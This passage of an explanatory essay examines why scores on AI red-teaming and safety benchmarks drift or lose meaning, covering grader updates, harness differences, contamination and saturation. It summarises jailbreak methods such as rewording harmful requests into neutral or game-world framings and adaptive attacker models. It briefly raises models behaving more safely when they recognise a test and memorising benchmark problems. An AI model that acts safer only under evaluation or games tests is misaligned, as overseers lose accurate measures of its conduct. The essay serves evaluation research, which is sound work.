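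She also can't repair the comparison by subtracting six points from every new score, because the gap between the graders depends on the true rate. By the formula for grader errors, grader 1 gives a score of 0.05 + 0.85a and grader 2 gives 0.15 + 0.65a, where a is the true rate. The two scores are equal when half of all attacks succeed. Grader 2's score is higher below that rate and lower above it, so a system with a true rate of 80% would go from 73% to 67%. Changing the grader can also hide progress. If the chatbot's developer cuts the true rate from 20% to 15% and then tests with grader 2, the reported rate rises from 22% to about 25%.

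A set of answers that people have labelled would let her compare the two graders directly. Garak's maintainers test some of their detectors this way, with labels from both people and LLMs. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes the published results file, which gives each tested detector's *recall* on hits (the TPR) and on passes (1 minus the FPR). A user can put both into the formula, but the maintainers haven't tested every detector, and the error rates may differ on the user's own target.

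*When Scanners Lie*, by four researchers at Fujitsu, shows how much garak's results could change with a different grader. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and graded every answer with both garak's own detectors and the model Grok 4.1, which was given a general description of a successful attack. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the category called Misleading. Some disagreements may have arisen because Grok's description of success was broader than the criteria of many garak detectors, which look for one specific thing. Opposite disagreements can cancel out in the attack success rate, but the reported rates still varied by up to 33% in either direction.

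The Fujitsu team then used GPT-5.2 as an independent check and estimated that replacing the detectors in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. If garak's maintainers made that change, users would get better verdicts but could no longer compare new scores with old ones.

### The Perspective API

Google changed a grader that many researchers relied on. Its Perspective API grades the answers in RealToxicityPrompts, and the dataset's creators had also used it to score the prompts before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the same prompts again in February 2023. The number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way.

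The dataset was designed to have 25,000 passages from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by 2023 the top quarter held only about 5,200 and the bottom quarter about 48,600.

Changes to Perspective affected rankings on HELM, Stanford University's public comparison of language models. HELM's staff had graded each model's answers when they added the model, so different versions of Perspective had graded different models. Pozzobon and colleagues regraded the stored answers of all 37 models in April 2023. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and climbed from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but fell three places because other models' scores had improved. Many models had nearly the same score, so small changes moved them many places, though the least toxic models hardly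 moved.

Papers that borrowed old figures had the same problem. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making a model's answers less toxic, compared it with older methods using results from an earlier paper. The main measure was the toxicity of the worst of 25 answers to each prompt, averaged over all prompts. When UDDIA's answers were regraded only a few months after publication, its figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' figures also had to be updated, and UDDIA then compared less favorably with them than it had in its own paper.

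Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained such large differences. Google posts some updates to a discussion group but warns that scores may change without notice. It retrains Perspective to correct weaknesses and biases, so the scores from 2023 may well be more accurate than those from 2020. The rankings were wrong because people compared scores from different versions of Perspective.

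### The same questions in another harness

The clearest measurements of how much a harness can change a score come from two general benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-AGI-3. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell by a third when AgentDojo was ported to Inspect, which suggests that security test scores also depend on the harness.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in its own paper. Hugging Face staff tested the same models with three programs that run the exam, and *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports their results.

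| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The programs introduced the questions in slightly different words and also chose the model's answer differently. The original program takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. HELM takes the most probable of all the words the model could produce next, so a model gets no point if that word isn't the right letter, even if it ranks the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together. That lowered LLaMA's score by about 15 points and put it behind Falcon, but raised GPT-NeoX's by about 7, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another.

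Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face started running all the models again. A model's MMLU score on the leaderboard could therefore rise or fall by many points overnight even though the model hadn't changed. An error in how the harness split text into tokens may also have affected the scores. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user blamed this error and estimated that a later version would give LLaMA-based models about five points more on average.

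ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The two headline scores used different settings for how much the model reasons, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allows a fairer comparison.

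| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These results show how much a score can depend on the harness, but not a change over time. The score's meaning would drift if ARC Prize replaced one harness with the other and kept reporting a single ARC-AGI-3 score. It plans instead to report results from both harnesses, clearly labeled.

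Many readers still missed the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a misleading comparison that was widely repeated, including earlier by TNW itself. It set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed both settings. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. The company benefits from the higher score, but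 testing this way is a sensible way to find out how a product will perform. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions, which requires a harness that doesn't favour any company.

The default settings of a red-teaming tool can have a similar effect. Garak reports *hit@k*, the share of prompts that get at least one harmful answer in k tries. By default, k is the number of answers Garak collected for each prompt. If each try had an independent 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, hit@k would be 67% with five answers per prompt and 89% with ten. Raising the default to ten would make targets look weaker. Garak prints the number of tries in the name, as in "hit@5", so a careful reader could see why the scores had changed.

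### Scores that depend on other models

Garak's Z-scores can drift even if the prompts, detectors and settings stay the same, because each score compares the target with a "bag" of reference models, which can change. According to garak's calibration page, the maintainers look for recent models in three size classes: 1 to 10 billion parameters, 11 to 99 billion, and 100 billion or more. They take at most two from any provider and prefer open-weight models because those are easiest to test. The page gives no schedule for replacing the models and refers readers to a source code file for the current list.

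Suppose the bag contains five models, and a bank's chatbot passes 82% of a probe's tests every year. After the first year, the maintainers replace the two weakest models. A year later, they replace the three remaining original models.

| | Reference models' pass rates | Average | Standard deviation | Chatbot's Z-score | Chatbot's rank among the six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 60, 60, 70, 80, 80 | 70 | 10 | +1.2 | 1st |
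| Second year | 70, 80, 80, 95, 95 | 84 | 10.8 | −0.2 | 3rd |
| Third year | 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 92 | 2.7 | −3.7 | 6th |

The chatbot has dropped from first to last without changing. Its Z-score falls partly because the reference models' average has risen and partly because their scores have moved closer together, so a ten-point gap moves the Z-score further. Garak sets a minimum standard deviation, which may make the third result less extreme. It grades the top 15% of the expected range as great and the bottom 15% as terrible, so the chatbot's relative grade would fall from the best to the worst and lower its combined grade too.

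Garak's reports give the pass rate next to the Z-score, so this kind of drift is easy to detect. If the pass rate stays at 82% while the Z-score falls, the change is probably in the reference models. The Z-score is still useful to a buyer, who would want to know that five recent models do better than the chatbot. But if the bank's managers saw only the Z-score, they might look for a fault caused by a recent update when there isn't one.

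### Using a score for something new

A score can also change meaning even if the test stays the same. AdvBench was first used to test one attack, and later researchers used it to evaluate quite different ones. Readers also change a score's meaning if they treat AgentDojo's 11% score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the risk from a determined attacker.

Garak's maintainers try to prevent this with blunt warnings. In the FAQ, they answer "No" to the question of whether garak's results have scientific validity. They also warn that anyone who relies on the overall 1.0 to 5.0 grade instead of the full report is taking a security risk, "without exceptions".

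The bank might nevertheless write into a contract that its supplier's chatbot must earn at least 4.0. The grade was meant as a rough summary for someone who would also read the failures, but the bank would be using it as a pass mark without reading them. A chatbot that earned 4.2 could still fail at what the bank cares about most, such as keeping account details private.

To notice this change, someone has to compare the contract with the tool's documentation. Checking the calculations would not reveal it, because every number is correct. The bank could also test whether the grade works for its new purpose by having a skilled tester attack several chatbots and checking whether those with higher grades resist the attacks better.

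### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to pin the version, so that everyone uses the same items, grader and harness. Inspect Evals suggests two ways to compare a new model with one tested on an earlier version. The tester can run the new model on the earlier version and accept any faults that later releases fixed. Or the tester can run the old model on the current version, which avoids those faults but requires another run for every old model and is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. Inspect Evals warns that either approach can be expensive, especially for tests of agents.

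A pin also has to cover every part of the test, including the grader. A researcher who had kept an exact copy of RealToxicityPrompts would still have got different scores in 2023, because the grader ran on Google's computers and had changed. Mozilla.ai uses software to enforce a strict rule for the AI safety filter scores it lists. Under *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores count as comparable only if the dataset revision, metric, harness and other details all match. This prevents careless comparisons but can also forbid harmless ones, for example when a new revision only corrects a file name.

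Archived outputs help people work out why a score changed. Stanford CRFM responded to the confusion over MMLU by publishing its full prompts and the models' predictions, as *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains. A reader who gets a different score can check whether the prompts differ or only the answers. Garak's users can keep their logs for the same purpose, but garak's *analyze* warns that the analysis tools expect logs from the same version and may not be able to read older ones. An archive of jailbreak results contains working attacks and harmful answers, so its owners may have to restrict access, which limits who can check the results.

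If the old answers were archived, a tester can run the new grader on them. In the two-grader example, January's 22% would become 28%, and she would see that the chatbot had stayed the same. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regrading published answers before any comparison, and assuming that scores for unpublished answers are out of date. Regrading requires paying to grade every old answer again, and it can overturn rankings that people have already cited. It doesn't help if the harness has changed, since the model might have given different answers under the new one.

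Regrading only part of a test can also mislead. RealToxicityPrompts sorts its prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their Perspective scores, and researchers report results for each group. Pozzobon and colleagues found that regrading the models' answers but keeping the prompts' old labels made the models look less toxic than regrading both. This is probably because the prompts that Perspective still scores as toxic are the most extreme and draw the most toxic answers.

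Maintainers can update a benchmark and still compare models across versions by keeping some *anchor items*, which stay the same from one version to the next. If a new version has 300 requests and 100 of them come from the old one, a tester can compare an old model with a new one on those 100. But with only 100 requests, an attack success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so she could easily miss a real change of six points. Developers also have more time to prepare for requests that never change.

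Anchors work better for detecting a new grader. Pozzobon and colleagues propose that benchmarks such as HELM keep a control set of fixed texts and grade it again whenever they add a model. If its scores change, the maintainers should regrade every earlier model, and mark or remove any results they can't regrade. Because the texts stay the same, even a few changed verdicts would indicate that the grader had been updated, unless its verdicts were already inconsistent. The control set has to include difficult cases, such as a story about bomb-making that contains no useful instructions, because a new grader might treat those differently while still grading plain refusals the same way.

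Testers can rule out silent updates by downloading an open-weight grader and running it themselves, as HarmBench and JailbreakBench allow. They then need hardware that can run it, which is expensive for JailbreakBench's 70-billion-parameter model. Developers can also train their models against a grader that anyone can download.

A frozen grader's accuracy can still drift, because its error rates depend on the answers it receives. The error rates of HarmBench's grader, for example, changed when answers were rewritten as stories. If next year's models answer with stories more often, the grader will probably underestimate their ASR. *When Scanners Lie* warns that rule-based graders have a similar problem when models change how they refuse. Testers therefore still need the hand checks that Beyer and colleagues recommend.

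### Why some drift is worth accepting

All these remedies protect comparisons with the past, which many users of red-teaming tools don't need. A buyer choosing between two chatbots can test both in the same week with the same version. A developer checking whether a repair worked can run the old and new chatbots through today's test. Both need a test that includes the attacks people are using now, and if a maintainer freezes the test to protect old scores, it becomes less likely to include them every year. For this reason, it makes sense for Garak to allow moving targets.

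Pozzobon and colleagues observe that ideas of toxicity also change over time and differ between places. If Google had frozen Perspective in 2020, all later scores would be comparable, but they would depend on a judgement that Google has since tried to correct. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, make a related argument about models that work with both images and text. They want "living" tests that people keep renewing, because models quickly master fixed ones.

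This argument assumes that the tester still has the old system. A developer can keep a copy, but an outsider can't run a commercial model that its owner has withdrawn, so the old score may be the only record of how the model behaved. Users also have to know that the test has changed. Garak gives its users a version number and a checksum, but HELM's readers in early 2023 weren't warned that Perspective had changed, and were comparing models graded by different versions of it.

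## When an unchanged test stops being informative

Leaving every part of a test unchanged, including its grader, keeps the scores comparable, but they become less informative as models change, developers learn what the test contains, and attackers move on to methods it doesn't include. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) sent the requests from three well-known benchmarks to ten models. The average attack success rate was 3.9% for AdvBench, 10.6% for HarmBench and 3.5% for StrongREJECT. They then had an LLM reword the requests while keeping their harmful purpose, and the averages rose to 87.5%, 79.1% and 88.1%.

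A buyer can't conclude from the first three figures alone that current models almost never help with harmful requests. These models may well be safer than those of 2023, but a model can also do well on an old test because its training data included the test, because its developer trained it to refuse those particular requests, or because the developer has blocked the attacks the test uses. Any of these can lead to saturation, in which scores bunch at one end and the test no longer distinguishes between systems.

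### Saturation

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against one chatbot and 2% of the time against another. With 100 requests to each, a tester would expect one success against the first and two against the second. But in about 39% of such tests, the second chatbot would appear at least as safe as the first by chance. Using 10,000 requests would mostly solve that problem, but the grader's false positives could still outnumber the real successes.

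In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. For the better-documented benchmarks, they drew 1,079 curves, each showing the best score to date on one measure, and sorted the curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
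| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

The 35% may include benchmarks that are not saturated, because a curve can also flatten when nobody has found a better method or researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues included only curves with at least five results over at least a year, which would exclude a test that models solved almost at once. They also estimate that their database held only about a third of published record results.

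A red-teaming benchmark can be abandoned too soon. Even without new models, it can become informative again if a stronger attack raises the attack success rate (ASR). On AgentDojo, a stronger attack raised the ASR against Claude from 11% to 81%.

### Contamination

A model that saw an exam-style benchmark question and its answer during training may only have to remember the answer. Wohnig and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from the MMLU exam 57% of the time, well above chance.

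A set of harmful requests has no answer key, so contamination could raise or lower a model's scores. Training on web pages that show the requests next to refusals might make a model more likely to refuse them, while training on pages of successful jailbreaks might make it more likely to comply.

Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe how the makers of image benchmarks have dealt with contamination. At first they withheld the answers. Once developers were training models on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of web data, researchers had to look for overlaps between the test and training data afterwards. The makers of some newer tests keep collecting fresh items instead.

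*HARC* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, reports that one of its training datasets covered the same topics as the test prompts but didn't contain the prompts themselves. Researchers who have the training data can easily check for this kind of overlap, but outsiders don't have that data for most commercial models. A search for identical prompts also misses reworded ones.

### Training on the known requests

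A developer can also deliberately train a model to refuse the requests in AdvBench. This can be legitimate, since a model should refuse them, but the score then measures how well the model learned that list and is weaker evidence of how it responds to other harmful requests.

Holding back part of AdvBench for the final test wouldn't help much, because so many of its requests are alike that training a model on half of them would cover much of the other half too. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of the requests were near-identical to at least one other, and over 11% were almost exact copies. By a looser measure of similarity, only 11% were unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of maths problems. The 24 bomb requests that StrongREJECT's creators complained about were a small part of this repetition.

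Golchin and Wetter blame alarming phrases such as "without getting caught", which both AdvBench and HarmBench overuse. Real attackers are rarely so blunt, and models may have learned to refuse the phrases rather than the purpose behind them. In their experiment, an LLM replaced such phrases with neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into settings such as a game world. Another LLM then judged whether each answer was both unsafe and practical.

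The jump from 3.9% to 87.5% is good evidence that refusals depend heavily on wording. It is much weaker evidence that anyone trained on AdvBench, since training on other blunt requests could have the same effect. The rewording is also itself an attack, and it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time when the program could retry its failures. The grader may have overrated some answers set in a game world. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers wanted better datasets.

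A blunt request may also look like a test. A model that could recognise tests might be more careful during them than with ordinary users, which would lower its attack success rate without making it safer. Golchin and Wetter's experiment can't distinguish test recognition from a reaction to alarming words.

### Blocked attacks

When researchers publish an attack, developers can prepare for it. For example, a filter for strings of nonsense text might stop the GCG attack released with AdvBench but miss a persuasive message in ordinary English. A benchmark that kept using GCG would then show a low ASR even if other attacks easily succeeded against the model.

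Attackers that adapt to a target's replies often succeed where a fixed list of attacks fails. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), the test requests caused almost no harmful output when the researchers sent them directly. When four reasoning models acted as attackers, they obtained the most harmful grade of answer for all but two requests. The paper reports this as a 97% attack success rate, where a request apparently counts as a success if any attacker got any target to answer it. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave such answers to only 2.9% of requests.

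*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested newer models and counted a success only if at least four of five graders from different companies agreed. When the models answered, one automated attacker, which searches through many versions of an attack, succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. As a share of all attempts, its success rates were about 9%, 5% and 9%. Fable 5 looks better by the second measure mainly because it answered only 56% of the time.

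### Scores that follow general ability

Scores on an unchanged safety test can also improve because models have become more capable, without any work on safety. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined each chat model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

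| Test of resistance to attack | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| ANLI, language questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, language tasks with altered text | 65.5% |
| GCG on HarmBench | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks on HarmBench | −31.4% |
| TAP, an automated attacker, on HarmBench | −42.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. ANLI shows how this can happen to an unchanged test. Its creators collected questions that fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its scores mostly tracked general capability.

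The jailbreak tests show the opposite pattern, with more capable models tending to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. Growing capability therefore probably doesn't explain today's low scores on HarmBench's original requests. But Ren and colleagues compared models available in 2024, and the relationship may have changed as developers put more work into safeguards. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

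### Telling a safer system from a familiar test

The obvious check is to try new requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports this check for ten guard models, classifiers meant to block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public sources but 33.8% of 145 new ones. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 points.

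Young suspects contamination, but more than half of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, so the new prompts may simply have been harder. He recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy. The gap in accuracy between old and new prompts would be a poor measure of generalisation on its own, since a guard that got half of each set wrong would have no gap.

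A better comparison would use fresh requests that match the old ones in topic, bluntness and seriousness, with an older model as a control. AdvBench came out in July 2023, so a model finished before then can't have trained on it. If the fresh requests are harder, they should also succeed more often against the older model. The results might look like this:

| | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on fresh requests | Difference |
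| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| New model, if it is safer | 3% | 8% | 5 points |
| New model, if it mostly knows the list | 3% | 35% | 32 points |

The two new models score the same on AdvBench and differ only on the fresh requests. With 100 requests in each set, chance couldn't plausibly explain a 32-point difference, though the test could miss a much smaller effect.

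The tester also needs to know in what way the model is familiar with the test. To check whether the developer has only blocked published attacks, she can keep the same requests and use an attack the developer hasn't seen. To check whether the model reacts to alarming words, she can put those words into harmless requests. If a model won't discuss how the thieves in a film avoid getting caught, it has probably learned to refuse requests containing the phrase "avoid getting caught".

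### What newer tests cost

Maintainers have several ways to keep a test informative as developers adapt to it, but each makes the test harder for outsiders to check or its results harder to compare with older ones.

| Remedy | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refreshed items | Small, if maintainers publish the old items | Scores from different rounds cover different requests |
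| Hidden items | Outsiders can't inspect the requests or repeat the test | Small, as long as the items stay secret and unchanged |
| Live competition | Organisers may have to withhold successful attacks | Results depend on who takes part and how hard they try |
| Retirement | None, if the old test stays available | New models have no score to compare with older ones |

Keeping a test fresh takes continual work. Wohnig and colleagues cite LiveBench, which changes its tasks every month but depends on one team's willingness to continue. Their proposal, PeerBench, would replace only part of the test each round, so the remaining questions could serve as anchors for comparing scores between rounds.

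Hidden items prevent accidental contamination, but they may not stay hidden from the company under test. Testing a commercial chatbot sends the items to the company's servers, and the company could keep a copy. A contract can forbid this, though outsiders would have trouble checking that the company complied. Hidden items can also help detect training to the test. AILuminate has both a practice set and a hidden official set, so MLCommons could look for models that do much better on the practice set.

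Live competitions are the best of these remedies for finding new attacks, since people have a reason to try something the developer hasn't prepared for. But Wohnig and colleagues point out that these contests run only occasionally and have no systematic way of combining scores. If fewer attacks succeed this year than last, the models may be safer, or the best attackers may not have entered.

### How OpenAI dropped two coding benchmarks

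SWE-bench tests coding, not safety, but it is a well-documented case of a major user giving up a benchmark. The original version came out in 2023 with problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The benchmark uses software tests to check whether a model has fixed each problem. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't given in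 the problem.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which helped it guess what the hidden test required. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. A model could therefore raise its score by memorizing more of the benchmark, without getting better at programming.

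OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 problems broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. If that is right, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken problems. The reviewers did find some tests lax enough to accept incomplete solutions.

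The first audit would mostly have missed that kind of fault, because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks and could gain by dropping one on which a rival does better. But it published its reasons in enough detail for others to dispute them.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark after OpenAI's decision. It labels the benchmark "Flawed" and describes Epoch's own tests on 484 of the 500 problems.

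### Who could retire a red-teaming benchmark

MLCommons could retire AILuminate by refusing to run the official prompts, but AdvBench's creators could only publish a warning, because anyone can keep using the list. Removing a benchmark from a collection such as Inspect Evals would make it less convenient to run, but not impossible.

Researchers would also have to stop expecting results on a retired test. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of four sets derived from them. Branford and Kraft argue that people keep using benchmarks with known faults partly because they lack a better alternative. A retirement notice is therefore more likely to work if it comes with a replacement that others can run.

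It would also help if maintainers agreed, before anyone sees the scores, to retire a prompt set as a measure of progress once the leading systems' scores all fall within the margin of error. They could keep it as a basic check, since a new model that failed the old requests would still have a problem. If matched fresh requests produced a much higher ASR, maintainers should warn readers that the earlier low scores had overstated how safe the models were.

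A large developer can also retire a test from its own evaluations, as OpenAI did when it replaced its version of StrongREJECT with a test of its own. When it dropped SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, OpenAI pointed other developers to a public successor.
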